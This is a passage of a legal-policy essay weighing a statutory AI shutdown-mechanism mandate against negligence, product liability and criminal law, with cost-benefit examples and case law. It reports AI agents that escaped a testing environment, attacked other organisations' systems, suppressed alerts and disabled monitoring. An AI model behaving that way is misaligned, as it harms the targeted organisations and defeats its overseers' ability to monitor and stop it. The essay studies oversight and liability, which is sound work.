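Causation is often harder to prove. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, applies the problem of many hands to AI: so many people design, train, supply and monitor a system that a court may be unable to find the critical mistake. A system that learns may also behave in ways that none of them could have foreseen, which weakens the link between any one person's mistake and the damage. In Moss's case, those who may have made the critical mistake include the people who trained Larkfield's model, the engineers who wrote the agent's tools and the customer who gave it access to a network. A regulator who charges Larkfield with lacking a shutdown mechanism does not have to prove whose mistake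 caused the damage.

The developer's state of mind is also irrelevant, at least for a civil fine. Larkfield may have meant well and tested thoroughly and still have broken the law. Because the statute names the required feature, there is also no need to compare the system with rival designs. In a product case, that comparison usually becomes a contest between expert witnesses over what a better product would have looked like and cost.

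An inspector could settle most of the remaining questions by asking Larkfield to stop its agent and timing how long that takes. The two sides might still dispute whether the statute covers Larkfield and whether a slow or partial mechanism counts, but careful drafting can narrow both disputes.

Because a missing mechanism is so easy to prove, the regulator will also win cases against developers whose systems would never have hurt anyone. Defenders of the rule have to explain why those fines are worth imposing.

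### When rules beat lawsuits

The standard explanation comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares safety rules with the threat of lawsuits as ways of controlling the risk of accidents. Lawsuits work badly when the company could not pay for all the harm or might never be sued, while rules work badly when the regulator knows less than the company about the risk and how to reduce it. The cost of running each system also matters. Shavell concluded that societies mostly choose sensibly, leaving everyday accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

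Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) defines a company as "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what it legally owes for the harm it has done. The effect on a company's decisions is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here.

Suppose Larkfield has $500 million in assets. Without a shutdown mechanism, there is a 1% chance each year that its agent will cause a loss of $2 billion. With one, the chance is 0.4%. The mechanism costs $6 million a year, mostly for engineers on call. For society as a whole, it is a good buy:

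(1% − 0.4%) × $2 billion = $12 million a year in expected losses avoided

But Larkfield can never pay more than it has. Even if it is strictly liable for everything its agent does, the mechanism saves it only this much:

(1% − 0.4%) × $500 million = $3 million a year in expected payments avoided

A company that cared only about money would not spend $6 million to save $3 million. The mechanism would pay for itself only if the company had at least $1 billion in assets. A negligence rule gives Larkfield a somewhat stronger incentive, because a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. If courts treated the mechanism as proper care, building it would save Larkfield the whole 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, which is still less than the $6 million cost.

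The chance of escaping a lawsuit has a similar effect. If Larkfield had the full $2 billion, it could pay for everything, and under strict liability the mechanism would save it $12 million, provided the victims always sued and won. If they did so less than half the time, the saving would drop below $6 million and Larkfield would again have no financial reason to build the mechanism.

A fine for the missing mechanism can close the gap because the company owes it before an accident, while it still has money, and because the fine can be much smaller than the loss. With $500 million in assets and strict liability, Larkfield's financial incentive to build the mechanism is $3 million a year too small. If a regulator has a one-in-ten chance each year of discovering the violation, a fine of just over $30 million is enough. Larkfield can pay that, and the House bill's maximum would reach $30 million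 in 15 days.

The result depends heavily on how well the mechanism works. If it reduced the annual risk from 1% to only 0.8%, it would prevent $4 million of expected losses at a cost of $6 million, and a law requiring it would waste money.

#### Do the conditions hold for frontier AI?

Whether developers of the most capable models are judgment proof depends on the size of the accident. If courts awarded $10 million per death, a developer would owe $100 million for ten deaths, the House bill's threshold for an incident of unintended harm. A company with $500 million in annual AI revenue could probably pay that or insure against it. Ten thousand deaths would cost $100 billion, which few companies in any industry could pay. This part of Shavell's argument therefore supports a shutdown rule much more strongly for catastrophes than for incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

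Shavell's argument also fits badly with the House bill's revenue threshold, which exempts the companies that lawsuits are least likely to deter, such as a start-up that has spent its investors' money on computing and has little left to lose. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so it followed his argument more closely.

Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) considered this because people who could not pay for the harm they might do will take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often. But a requirement large enough to cover a catastrophe would leave AI development to a few very large companies, whereas a smaller company could afford a shutdown mechanism.

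The worry that no one will sue is realistic for attacks by AI agents. Hugging Face learned whose models had broken in because OpenAI came forward, and a less candid developer might have kept quiet. But developers of hosted models have records of what their systems do, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI within four months of the disclosure. Lawsuits are therefore a real threat to these developers, though perhaps not a reliable one.

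Developers understand their AI models much better than any agency does. This normally weakens the case for regulation, and it is a good reason not to let an agency dictate how models are trained. A shutdown rule requires less knowledge, because the agency only has to find out whether the developer can stop a model, not predict what the model will do. Someone still has to decide what an adequate mechanism looks like for a system spread over several data centres, and whether it is worth the cost. Rand Paul's complaint, reported by A News, that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements is strongest here, especially against a bill that gives the agency 90 days.

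Outside testers could supply some of the missing expertise. California's report recommends them, and a pending bipartisan bill in Congress would have federally licensed independent verification organisations audit frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Parts of the industry object. Rep. Ted Lieu compared the AI Kill Switch Act to car crash testing in a CNBC interview that his office republished. Regulators use crash tests to learn whether a car protects people, but his bill does not require anyone to test the switch.

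Shavell (2012) later found that a negligence rule costs less to enforce than regulation, because a regulator has to check companies whether or not anything has gone wrong, while a court examines a company's conduct only after harm. Courts can therefore examine each case more closely. This difference would be a serious objection to a law covering every AI product, but it matters less for a law covering models that cost over $100 million in computing, because few companies build them.

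Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that using both regulation and liability is generally best, because regulators lack information and some liability claims are never brought or go unpaid. His work supports a duty to build a shutdown mechanism in addition to ordinary liability. It gives no reason to exempt a company that has one from liability for the harm it does.

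### Could developers be guilty of a crime?

Just Security, a legal affairs site, explains that a crime generally requires a wrongful act or omission together with a guilty state of mind, such as intent. When an AI agent does something terrible that nobody wanted, the agent committed the act, but the people who might have had a guilty mind did not intend what happened.

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy made an early attempt to deal with this in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), which proposed three models. Under perpetration via another, a person who uses an AI system to commit a crime is guilty, just as an adult who sends a small child to deliver drugs is. Under the natural-probable-consequence model, programmers or users may be guilty of an offence they did not intend but should have foreseen. Under direct liability, the AI system itself is the offender.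 According to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), this last model works most easily for strict-liability offences such as speeding, which require no proof of intent.

None of the three deals well with Larkfield. It did not use the agent as a weapon, it can fairly argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, and convicting the agent would be pointless. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) doubt in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* that punishing a machine makes sense while machines cannot understand punishment.

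Gless and her co-authors are tougher on the people behind the machine. They argue that somebody who releases a self-teaching robot cannot plead that it is unpredictable, just as a zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot plead that tigers are. In German law the maker of a dangerous product can commit a crime by omission, for instance by failing to recall it after reports of accidents. But because society wants the benefits of such machines, Gless and her co-authors would convict operators only if they neglected reasonable measures to control the risk. A means of stopping the machine seems an obvious example. Still, the offences they discuss are injury and homicide, so an operator who neglected such a measure could be convicted of them only after somebody was hurt.

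The same is true of corporate negligence in Canada. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, cites the prosecution of the mining company Detour Gold for criminal negligence after an employee died from exposure to sodium cyanide. The company's fault was failing to deal with a known risk, but there would have been no such charge without the death.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an AI system that buys class materials for Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, which no one could have foreseen, and students die. The developers had lawful aims and took reasonable care, so no human can be convicted. A legislature could make it a crime to develop any system that might foreseeably cause some serious harm, but Abbott and Sarch reject that idea because every technology carries some risk and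 most of the internet's early developers would have been guilty.

A duty to install a shutdown mechanism avoids their objection, because developers would know exactly what to do and would not be punished if they did it. It could also allow a kind of prosecution that Abbott and Sarch find unavailable in the Harvard case. Criminal law sometimes builds a grave offence on a lesser one. In many US states, for example, a burglar whose victim dies of fright is guilty of murder. The careful Harvard developers could not be convicted this way, because they committed no lesser crime. If knowingly running a powerful system with no means of stopping it were a crime, legislators could attach a heavier penalty when people died as a result. Prosecutors would need to prove causation only to obtain the heavier penalty.

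Sachoulidou discusses an offence close to the basic one, a crime of endangerment committed by releasing an AI system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the release caused harm. Sachoulidou warns that the offence might stall useful research and would extend criminal law, which ought to be a last resort, to a great deal of ordinary business. "Sufficient safeguards" could also mean almost anything, and a developer might learn what it meant only at trial. A missing-mechanism offence is narrower because it names the safeguard required.

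The same article reports an argument by the Greek criminal lawyer Maria Kaiafa-Gbandi that helps supporters of a mandate even more. She argues that a person assigned to monitor an AI system and interrupt it when it becomes dangerous should not escape liability just because the system is unpredictable, provided that the law prescribes that duty. Sachoulidou adds that the supervisor must have real control over events, which somebody passively watching a screen may lack. A supervisor without a shutdown mechanism lacks that control, so the law has to require the mechanism before it can require anyone to intervene.

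*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an online forum, suggests a blunter approach, treating whatever an AI system does as the act of the company running it, including under criminal law. This would avoid the need to prove the company's own intent without creating a new duty. Courts would treat the July breach as though OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face. But they would have to decide what the AI system intended, which is at least as hard as deciding what its developer foresaw, and they could still act only after the harm had occurred.

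Legislators have begun proposing to criminalise the supply of unsafe AI, though not the absence of a shutdown mechanism. S. 3062, a US Senate bill (text published by Bill Sponsor), would make it an offence to design or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of soliciting minors into sexual conduct. Because the offence depends on the risk, a prosecutor would not need to prove that a child had been harmed. In Britain, the House of Lords approved amendments in March 2026 that would criminalise developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

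The Singapore Academy of Law's law reform committee asks in *Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) whether regulatory sanctions might be preferable to criminal penalties. For most missing mechanisms they probably are. A company that let its shutdown switch fall into disrepair deserves a fine, and a regulatory fine does not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal law is more useful against a manager who knows that nobody can stop a system and keeps it running anyway, because managers do not personally pay their employer's fines.

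### "Failure to prevent" offences in Britain

British law already makes companies criminally liable for failing to prevent something they did not intend. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation commits an offence if a person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win business for it. Prosecutors need not show that any director knew about the bribe. The company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence for fraud, which applies to large organisations and has been in force since September 2025. A company has a defence to that offence if it had reasonable prevention procedures, or if it was reasonable to have none.

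These offences solve the problem of corporate intent, and they put the burden of proving good procedures on the company, which knows most about them. A legislature could copy them and create an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious damage. Because an AI system, unlike a human briber, cannot commit a crime in law, the one necessary change would be to refer to conduct that would be criminal if a person did it.

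But a company with no anti-bribery procedures does not break section 7 until somebody pays a bribe. Switzerland's version, which Gless and colleagues describe, also requires a wrongful act. A company can be fined up to five million francs if poor organisation makes it impossible to trace the act to an individual. An AI offence on these lines would therefore punish harm, with an easier standard of proof. It would also have little effect on companies with no assets. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, of failing to prevent bribery. By then Skansen was dormant and had no assets, and the judge imposed no punishment.

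Workplace safety law is a closer model for a missing-mechanism rule. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, exposing the public to a risk is itself an offence. In 1993 the courts upheld the Science Museum in London's conviction after it let dangerous bacteria grow in its cooling system, without proof that anybody had breathed them in. The museum could have avoided conviction by proving that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

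### A model clause

A statute that combined the best parts of these models might read as follows.

1. A developer that trains or runs a covered AI system must at all times be able to stop it within 15 minutes of deciding to do so.
2. Stopping a system means ending its training and inference on every computer that the developer controls, directly or by contract, and cancelling any credentials the developer has given it.
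3. A developer that cannot do this violates this section, even if the system has harmed nobody and whatever other safeguards it has.
4. The developer has a defence if it proves that it tested the mechanism every month, that the fault arose after the last test, and that it repaired the mechanism or took the system out of service within 24 hours of discovering the fault.
5. The regulator may fine the developer up to $2 million for each day of violation.
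6. A senior manager commits an offence by allowing a system to keep running while knowing, or consciously disregarding a serious risk, that the developer cannot stop it.

The duty falls on whoever has control. A developer that publishes its model's weights would have to be able to stop only its own copies. Because the duty begins with training and does not depend on a sale, it would cover unreleased research models like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

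The clause requires a result and lets the developer choose the technology. The fifteen-minute limit is a placeholder that a regulator could change. The clock starts when the developer decides to stop the system, so the clause does nothing about developers who fail to notice that anything is wrong. OpenAI would probably have complied with it throughout July. Addressing the failure to notice would require a separate duty to monitor, which would bring back arguments about how much monitoring is reasonable.

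The standard is strict. If it required developers only to "take reasonable steps" to be able to stop their systems, Larkfield could argue that its rivals do no better and that a mechanism would cost too much, and the regulator would again have to compare designs. The EU's "appropriate and proportionate" wording allows much the same argument. Strict liability is easier to justify for a fine than for a conviction, although *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that legislators often use strict criminal liability in regulatory offences. The clause therefore ignores the company's state of mind but requires knowledge or recklessness from the manager, the same mental states as in S. 3062.

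The defence is narrower than the British ones, because good general procedures are not enough. It also fixes a weakness in the US House of Representatives bill, under which a company might benefit from never looking for faults, by denying the defence to any company that does not test.

A developer that complies with the clause can still be sued for negligence. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when innovation benefits society more than the innovator, meeting safety standards should sometimes reduce a company's liability and sometimes remove it, because the fear of litigation discourages useful activity. That is plausible for a full set of safety standards, but a single mechanism is a poor basis for immunity, since Larkfield might have an excellent switch and still let its agent attack Moss all night.

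The more often the regulator catches violators, the smaller the fine can be. In the example above, Larkfield would build its mechanism to avoid a $30 million fine if it had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. California's report suggests that developers should be able to demonstrate their mechanisms. If every developer had to do so once a year, the regulator would catch nearly all violators, and a fine of a little over $3 million would have the same effect.

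### Is a missing switch just a bad design?

The main conceptual objection is that this approach depends on a false distinction between leaving out a safety device and designing a product badly. Leaving out the device is itself a design choice, so a carmaker that sells a car without brakes has designed a bad car. On this view, lacking a shutdown mechanism is one kind of design defect, and courts already know how to deal with those.

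A supporter of the mandate should concede that the objection is right about wording, since almost any omission can be rephrased as an act. One can say that Larkfield failed to install a mechanism or that it released an agent without one. Sachoulidou's endangerment offence uses the second form, but a drafter could choose either without changing anything important. *Killer cars*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, suggests that the designer of a self-driving car might be an offender for not using state-of-the-art security against hackers, which one could equally call an omission or a bad design.

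The two charges still differ in who weighs the costs and benefits. In a design case, a court weighs them after an accident, looking at the whole product. Under the clause, the legislature has weighed them in advance for one feature, and Larkfield cannot substitute another safeguard. That can produce perverse results. The clause punishes a developer whose agent has no shutdown mechanism but is confined so tightly that it can barely do damage, while it does not punish one whose agent has a perfect shutdown mechanism and unrestricted internet access.

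Supporters can answer that most other safeguards depend on a prediction. Tight confinement works if the developer correctly predicted how the agent might get out, and OpenAI's prediction in July was wrong. A shutdown mechanism is useful when the prediction is wrong, because the people using it do not need to understand what the agent is doing or why. This is a strong reason to require a mechanism in addition to other safeguards, though it assumes that somebody notices the problem and that the agent cannot interfere with the switch.

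A design-defect claim, however it is phrased, also concerns a product's design, which courts usually judge as of the time of sale. According to Gless et al., US courts have repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update products they have already sold. But a shutdown capability depends on an organisation and can disappear without anybody redesigning anything. The engineer with the password might leave, a new contract with a cloud provider might omit the right to cut off the machines, or the night shift might go unstaffed. Larkfield could be able to stop its agent on Monday and unable to on Tuesday, even though the agent hadn't changed. A design-defect claim doesn't naturally cover that loss, but a duty to maintain the capability does.

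## The case for judging a missing mechanism only after harm

A design-defect claim may not cover a shutdown capability that lapses after the sale, but a negligence claim can. Courts ruled on broken and missing safety equipment long before AI systems existed, and in one of the best-known American cases they held a company liable for lacking equipment that no statute required.

### Two tugs without working radios

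In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The captains had missed the weather warnings broadcast from Arlington because the only radios on board were their personal sets, which did not work. The tugs' owner argued that neither tug had a duty, "statutory or otherwise", to carry a radio, according to the Southern District of New York's *The T.J. Hooper* (1931).

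The owner lost at trial and again on appeal. In the appeal opinion, which Whitney reproduces in *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand accepted that only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radios. But an adequate set was cheap and fairly reliable, and Hand thought a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that some precautions were "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

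Moss could use this case against Larkfield. If some developers keep engineers on call to stop their agents, a court can find that they are right and Larkfield is too lax, even if most of the industry is equally lax. Evidence from inside a company would also help. For example, NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. The case also covers neglect, since the tugs had radios that were broken, and a shutdown mechanism that nobody on the night shift can operate is about as useless.

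The appeal ruling came four years after the storm. Until then, a tug owner could only guess whether the law required a radio. A statute would have settled the question at once, but one passed in 1928 might have specified a type of radio that was obsolete by 1932.

### Weighing the cost against the risk

Hand later explained how to decide which precautions a careful company should take, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge called the Anna C had broken loose in New York harbour while the man employed to look after her was ashore. (He had been gone for 21 hours and invented a story to explain it.) Hand called the burden of a precaution B, the probability of an accident P and the size of the loss L. An owner who omits the precaution is careless if:

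B < P × L

A shutdown mechanism would remove only part of the risk, so the right comparison is between its cost and the part it removes. In the earlier example, the mechanism cost $6 million a year and avoided $12 million in expected losses, so Larkfield is careless without it. But suppose Larkfield could instead confine the agent tightly for $3 million a year, which would cut the risk to 0.1%, and that a shutdown mechanism would still prevent six in ten of the remaining accidents.

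| Larkfield's precautions | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a $2 billion loss | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Shutdown mechanism | $6 million | 0.4% | $8 million | $14 million |
| Confinement | $3 million | 0.1% | $2 million | $5 million |
| Both | $9 million | 0.04% | $0.8 million | $9.8 million |

Confinement alone is the cheapest choice for society. Adding a shutdown mechanism would cost $6 million and save only $1.2 million, so a court applying Hand's test should find that the confined Larkfield took proper care, but a regulator enforcing the model clause would still fine it. This is the best argument for letting courts judge the whole design, because a rule about one part can force a developer to pay for a precaution it has already made nearly redundant.

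This argument depends on the risk after confinement being 0.1%, though. If the real risk were above 0.5%, the mechanism would be worth its cost. OpenAI also thought it had isolated its models in July. Nobody, including judges, has enough accident records to tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.5% risk for a new kind of agent.

A court also has to estimate the risk after the accident, when it looks larger. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking people about a city's precautions against flooding. Only 24% of those who judged in advance thought the city should pay for the precaution, but 57% of those who learned a flood had happened thought it negligent for not paying. Hindsight bias in court could lead developers to buy shutdown mechanisms that aren't worth the money, the same mistake critics expect from a mandate. Legislators who write a bill within weeks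 of a famous breach may not judge the risk any more calmly.

### The saw that could have stopped

Moss could also challenge the product itself under the reasonable-alternative-design test. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law influence many US courts, adopted that test in 1998. The claimant must describe a better product and show that "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe".

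Carlos Osorio sued One World Technologies after badly injuring his hand on one of its cheap Ryobi table saws, which lacked a device that detects skin touching the blade and stops it within milliseconds. No regulation required the device, and hardly any saws on the market had it. Its inventor, Stephen Gass, had tried to license the technology to the big manufacturers, and he testified for Osorio. One World objected that the device would make a light, cheap saw heavier and much more expensive, and that Osorio's argument would condemn almost every table saw on sale. The jury awarded him $1.5 million, although it thought he was partly at fault. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the award because weighing those drawbacks against the injuries was the jury's job.

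The saw case closely resembles a claim over a missing shutdown mechanism. Osorio did not need a statute to bring his claim, and the manufacturer could ask the jury to consider the price, weight and usefulness of the whole saw. A developer could likewise show the jury how it confined and monitored its agent.

But another jury can weigh the same factors differently. In *Stollings v. Ryobi Technologies*, also about a saw without the device, the jurors found for the manufacturer. A different appeals court ordered a new trial in 2013 because the company's lawyers had made improper arguments. A manufacturer that read both cases would still not know whether its next saw needed the device.

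The law in California, where many AI developers are based, is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if an injured person proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That would help people who sue an AI company, since the company has nearly all the engineering records.

Two obstacles could stop Moss before a jury compared designs. First, a court might decide that a hosted AI agent isn't a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims about the design of a chatbot app go ahead, but judges elsewhere need not agree. Second, Moss's loss may not qualify for compensation, because many US courts refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss, and courts disagree about whether corrupted data is damaged property.

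### Would the mechanism have prevented the harm?

The tugs' owner also argued that turning back in the storm would have been extremely dangerous and achieved nothing. The other side had unusually good evidence against this. Witnesses indicated that the tugs' captains would have turned back if they had heard the forecasts, according to a summary of the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater that afternoon, and at least three of their captains had received the forecast.

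Moss is unlikely to find such a convenient comparison. It would have to prove that if the agent had had a shutdown mechanism, somebody at Larkfield would have noticed the attack, decided to stop the agent, and succeeded in time to prevent at least some of the damage.

A court can hold someone responsible for only the part of the harm that a missing mechanism would have prevented. After the barge Anna C broke loose, she drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Her missing attendant could not have prevented the collision, but he would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, which had pumps and could have kept her afloat. The Second Circuit separated the collision damage from the sinking damage and reduced the barge owner's compensation only for the sinking.

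A court could divide Moss's losses in the same way. Suppose Larkfield's agent corrupts records from 1 a.m. to 7 a.m., doing $1 million of damage an hour. An alarm would have reached an engineer at 3 a.m., and a working mechanism would have stopped the agent 15 minutes later. The absence of the mechanism cost Moss everything from 3.15 a.m. onwards:

3.75 hours × $1 million an hour = $3.75 million

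If no alarm would have reached anyone before 7 a.m., the missing mechanism caused Moss no harm, and Moss would have to sue over the poor monitoring instead.

Even a prompt alarm may not prevent harm, because people can ignore it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* recounts that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A faster switch would not have changed that decision. A court could still find the decision careless, and a claimant would quote OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

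People who prefer liability can defend the causation requirement as a test of whether shutdown mechanisms are useful. If claimants repeatedly fail to prove that one would have helped, legislators may be wrong to require them. That inference would be stronger if claimants had good access to the evidence. The developer holds the logs needed to establish when the attack became visible, and a victim might lose because those logs are incomplete.

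### What a statute adds to a lawsuit

A shutdown statute would make some of these claims easier. Under negligence per se, Moss would no longer need to persuade a court that a careful developer would have built the mechanism. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a buggy driver was in a crash while travelling after dark without the lights that New York law required. The state's highest court held that this was negligence in itself, but that it mattered only if the missing lights had contributed to the crash. California's rule is slightly weaker, because the breach only creates a presumption of negligence, which the company can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

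The statute must also be meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. Their owner lost the case because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. Larkfield could make a similar argument under a California shutdown law. The state's November recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, which existing state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage, according to CalMatters. A court might well decide that a law against catastrophes was not meant to protect a freight company's booking records. Legislators who want to protect victims of smaller attacks should write that purpose into the law.

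A statute can sometimes help a plaintiff with causation too. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that California required in a lifeguard's absence. Nobody saw how they died. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Moss could argue that a developer with nobody on duty has likewise deprived it of the best evidence. No court has yet shifted the burden of proof to an AI developer in this way, and Moss's argument would be much weaker if full logs survived.

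The EU gives a breach of safety law even more weight. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If the damage is typical of the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

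Suppose a company sells an AI system that regulates the pressure in a town's gas pipes but has no stop control. The pressure rises, the operators cannot interrupt the system, and a house burns down. Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to such systems from December 2027. After that, the missing control will probably breach it, and the householder could rely on both presumptions, though the company might still win by proving that the pressure rose too fast for anyone to react. Before that date, the householder has no breach of Article 14 to cite. Even without a breach, the Directive requires a court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

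Moss could not claim under the Directive, which is open only to individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. But the Directive does address safety features that disappear after the sale. A manufacturer remains liable for a defect that arises later if the cause is software or a missing safety update within its control.

Negligence per se and the presumption for breaching a safety rule both apply only if a legislature has already written the rule. They therefore support combining a mandate with liability, and they weaken the claim that courts are enough on their own.

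### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI tests how much existing law can do. He filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, and it is the first by a state over the company's cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. NPR reported that Bonta compared AI systems to cars and toys and told companies, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

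Bonta's suit uses two legal theories, neither of which is negligence or product liability. The first alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That comparison resembles Hand's, but it concerns a whole way of working rather than a single precaution.

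In the opening paragraphs of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", removed protections that it uses in its public models, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Those paragraphs focus on containment and monitoring and do not mention a missing shutdown mechanism. Later in the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cites OpenAI's discovery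 that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

This emphasis makes sense because OpenAI could stop its models once it knew what they were doing. A regulator who could act only if a shutdown mechanism was missing would probably have had no case. Bonta can pursue the failures that mattered, and this flexibility is the main practical advantage of general liability over a rule requiring one specific mechanism.

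He has also prepared for the defence that nobody could have predicted the attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents, and they may not all have been cyberattacks. On causation, the state claims that adequate monitoring and safeguards could have prevented the summer's escapes and hacks (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

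OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant. As a legal defence, it resembles the tug owner's, which Hand rejected because he would not let a whole trade set its own standard.

The state wants $2,500 from each of two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for each violation. The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, the penalties would be:

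80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That is a fifth of the penalty the House bill would allow for a single day without a shutdown mechanism. If the court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that Headwaters Wire lists from the complaint, the total would be $88 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and those profits could exceed the penalties.

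An injunction might matter more than the money. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, and a judge who agreed could require a shutdown capability. The judge would then set safety requirements for one company, after a trial in which both sides had called experts. Other developers would learn from the order, but it would not bind them.

The case also shows how slow judging after harm can be. Bonta filed it four months after the attack, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with most of it. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will keep sharing information.

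### Could stronger liability replace a mandate?

AI companies already face many lawsuits. Reuters counted eight states suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, and more than 30 private suits over one mass shooting in British Columbia. The Florida Attorney General has accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety. But ordinary damages only weakly deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

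The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to treat the most dangerous AI work as subject to strict liability, and to award punitive damages when a small accident reveals the risk of a much larger one that nobody could ever pay for. Suppose that for every 10,000 breaches like the one in July, one agent would cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The unpayable risk behind each breach is then:

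$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million

Under Weil's approach, the court would add about that much to the actual damages. The developer would pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had money, and could reduce that risk however worked best, for example by adding a shutdown mechanism, tightening confinement or not running the model.

US law would make such an award hard to obtain. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages will be constitutional. If the breach did $5 million of damage, Weil's $100 million would be 20 times as much. The court would also have to estimate how often a breach leads to disaster, and expert witnesses could disagree about that by a factor of a thousand. Legislators who require a shutdown mechanism also need some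 idea of the risk, but they do not have to convert it into a dollar amount in every case.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that insurers would have a reason to inspect safety measures before an accident. This might work well for breaches and moderate disasters. But Anthropic warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from the worst disasters, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

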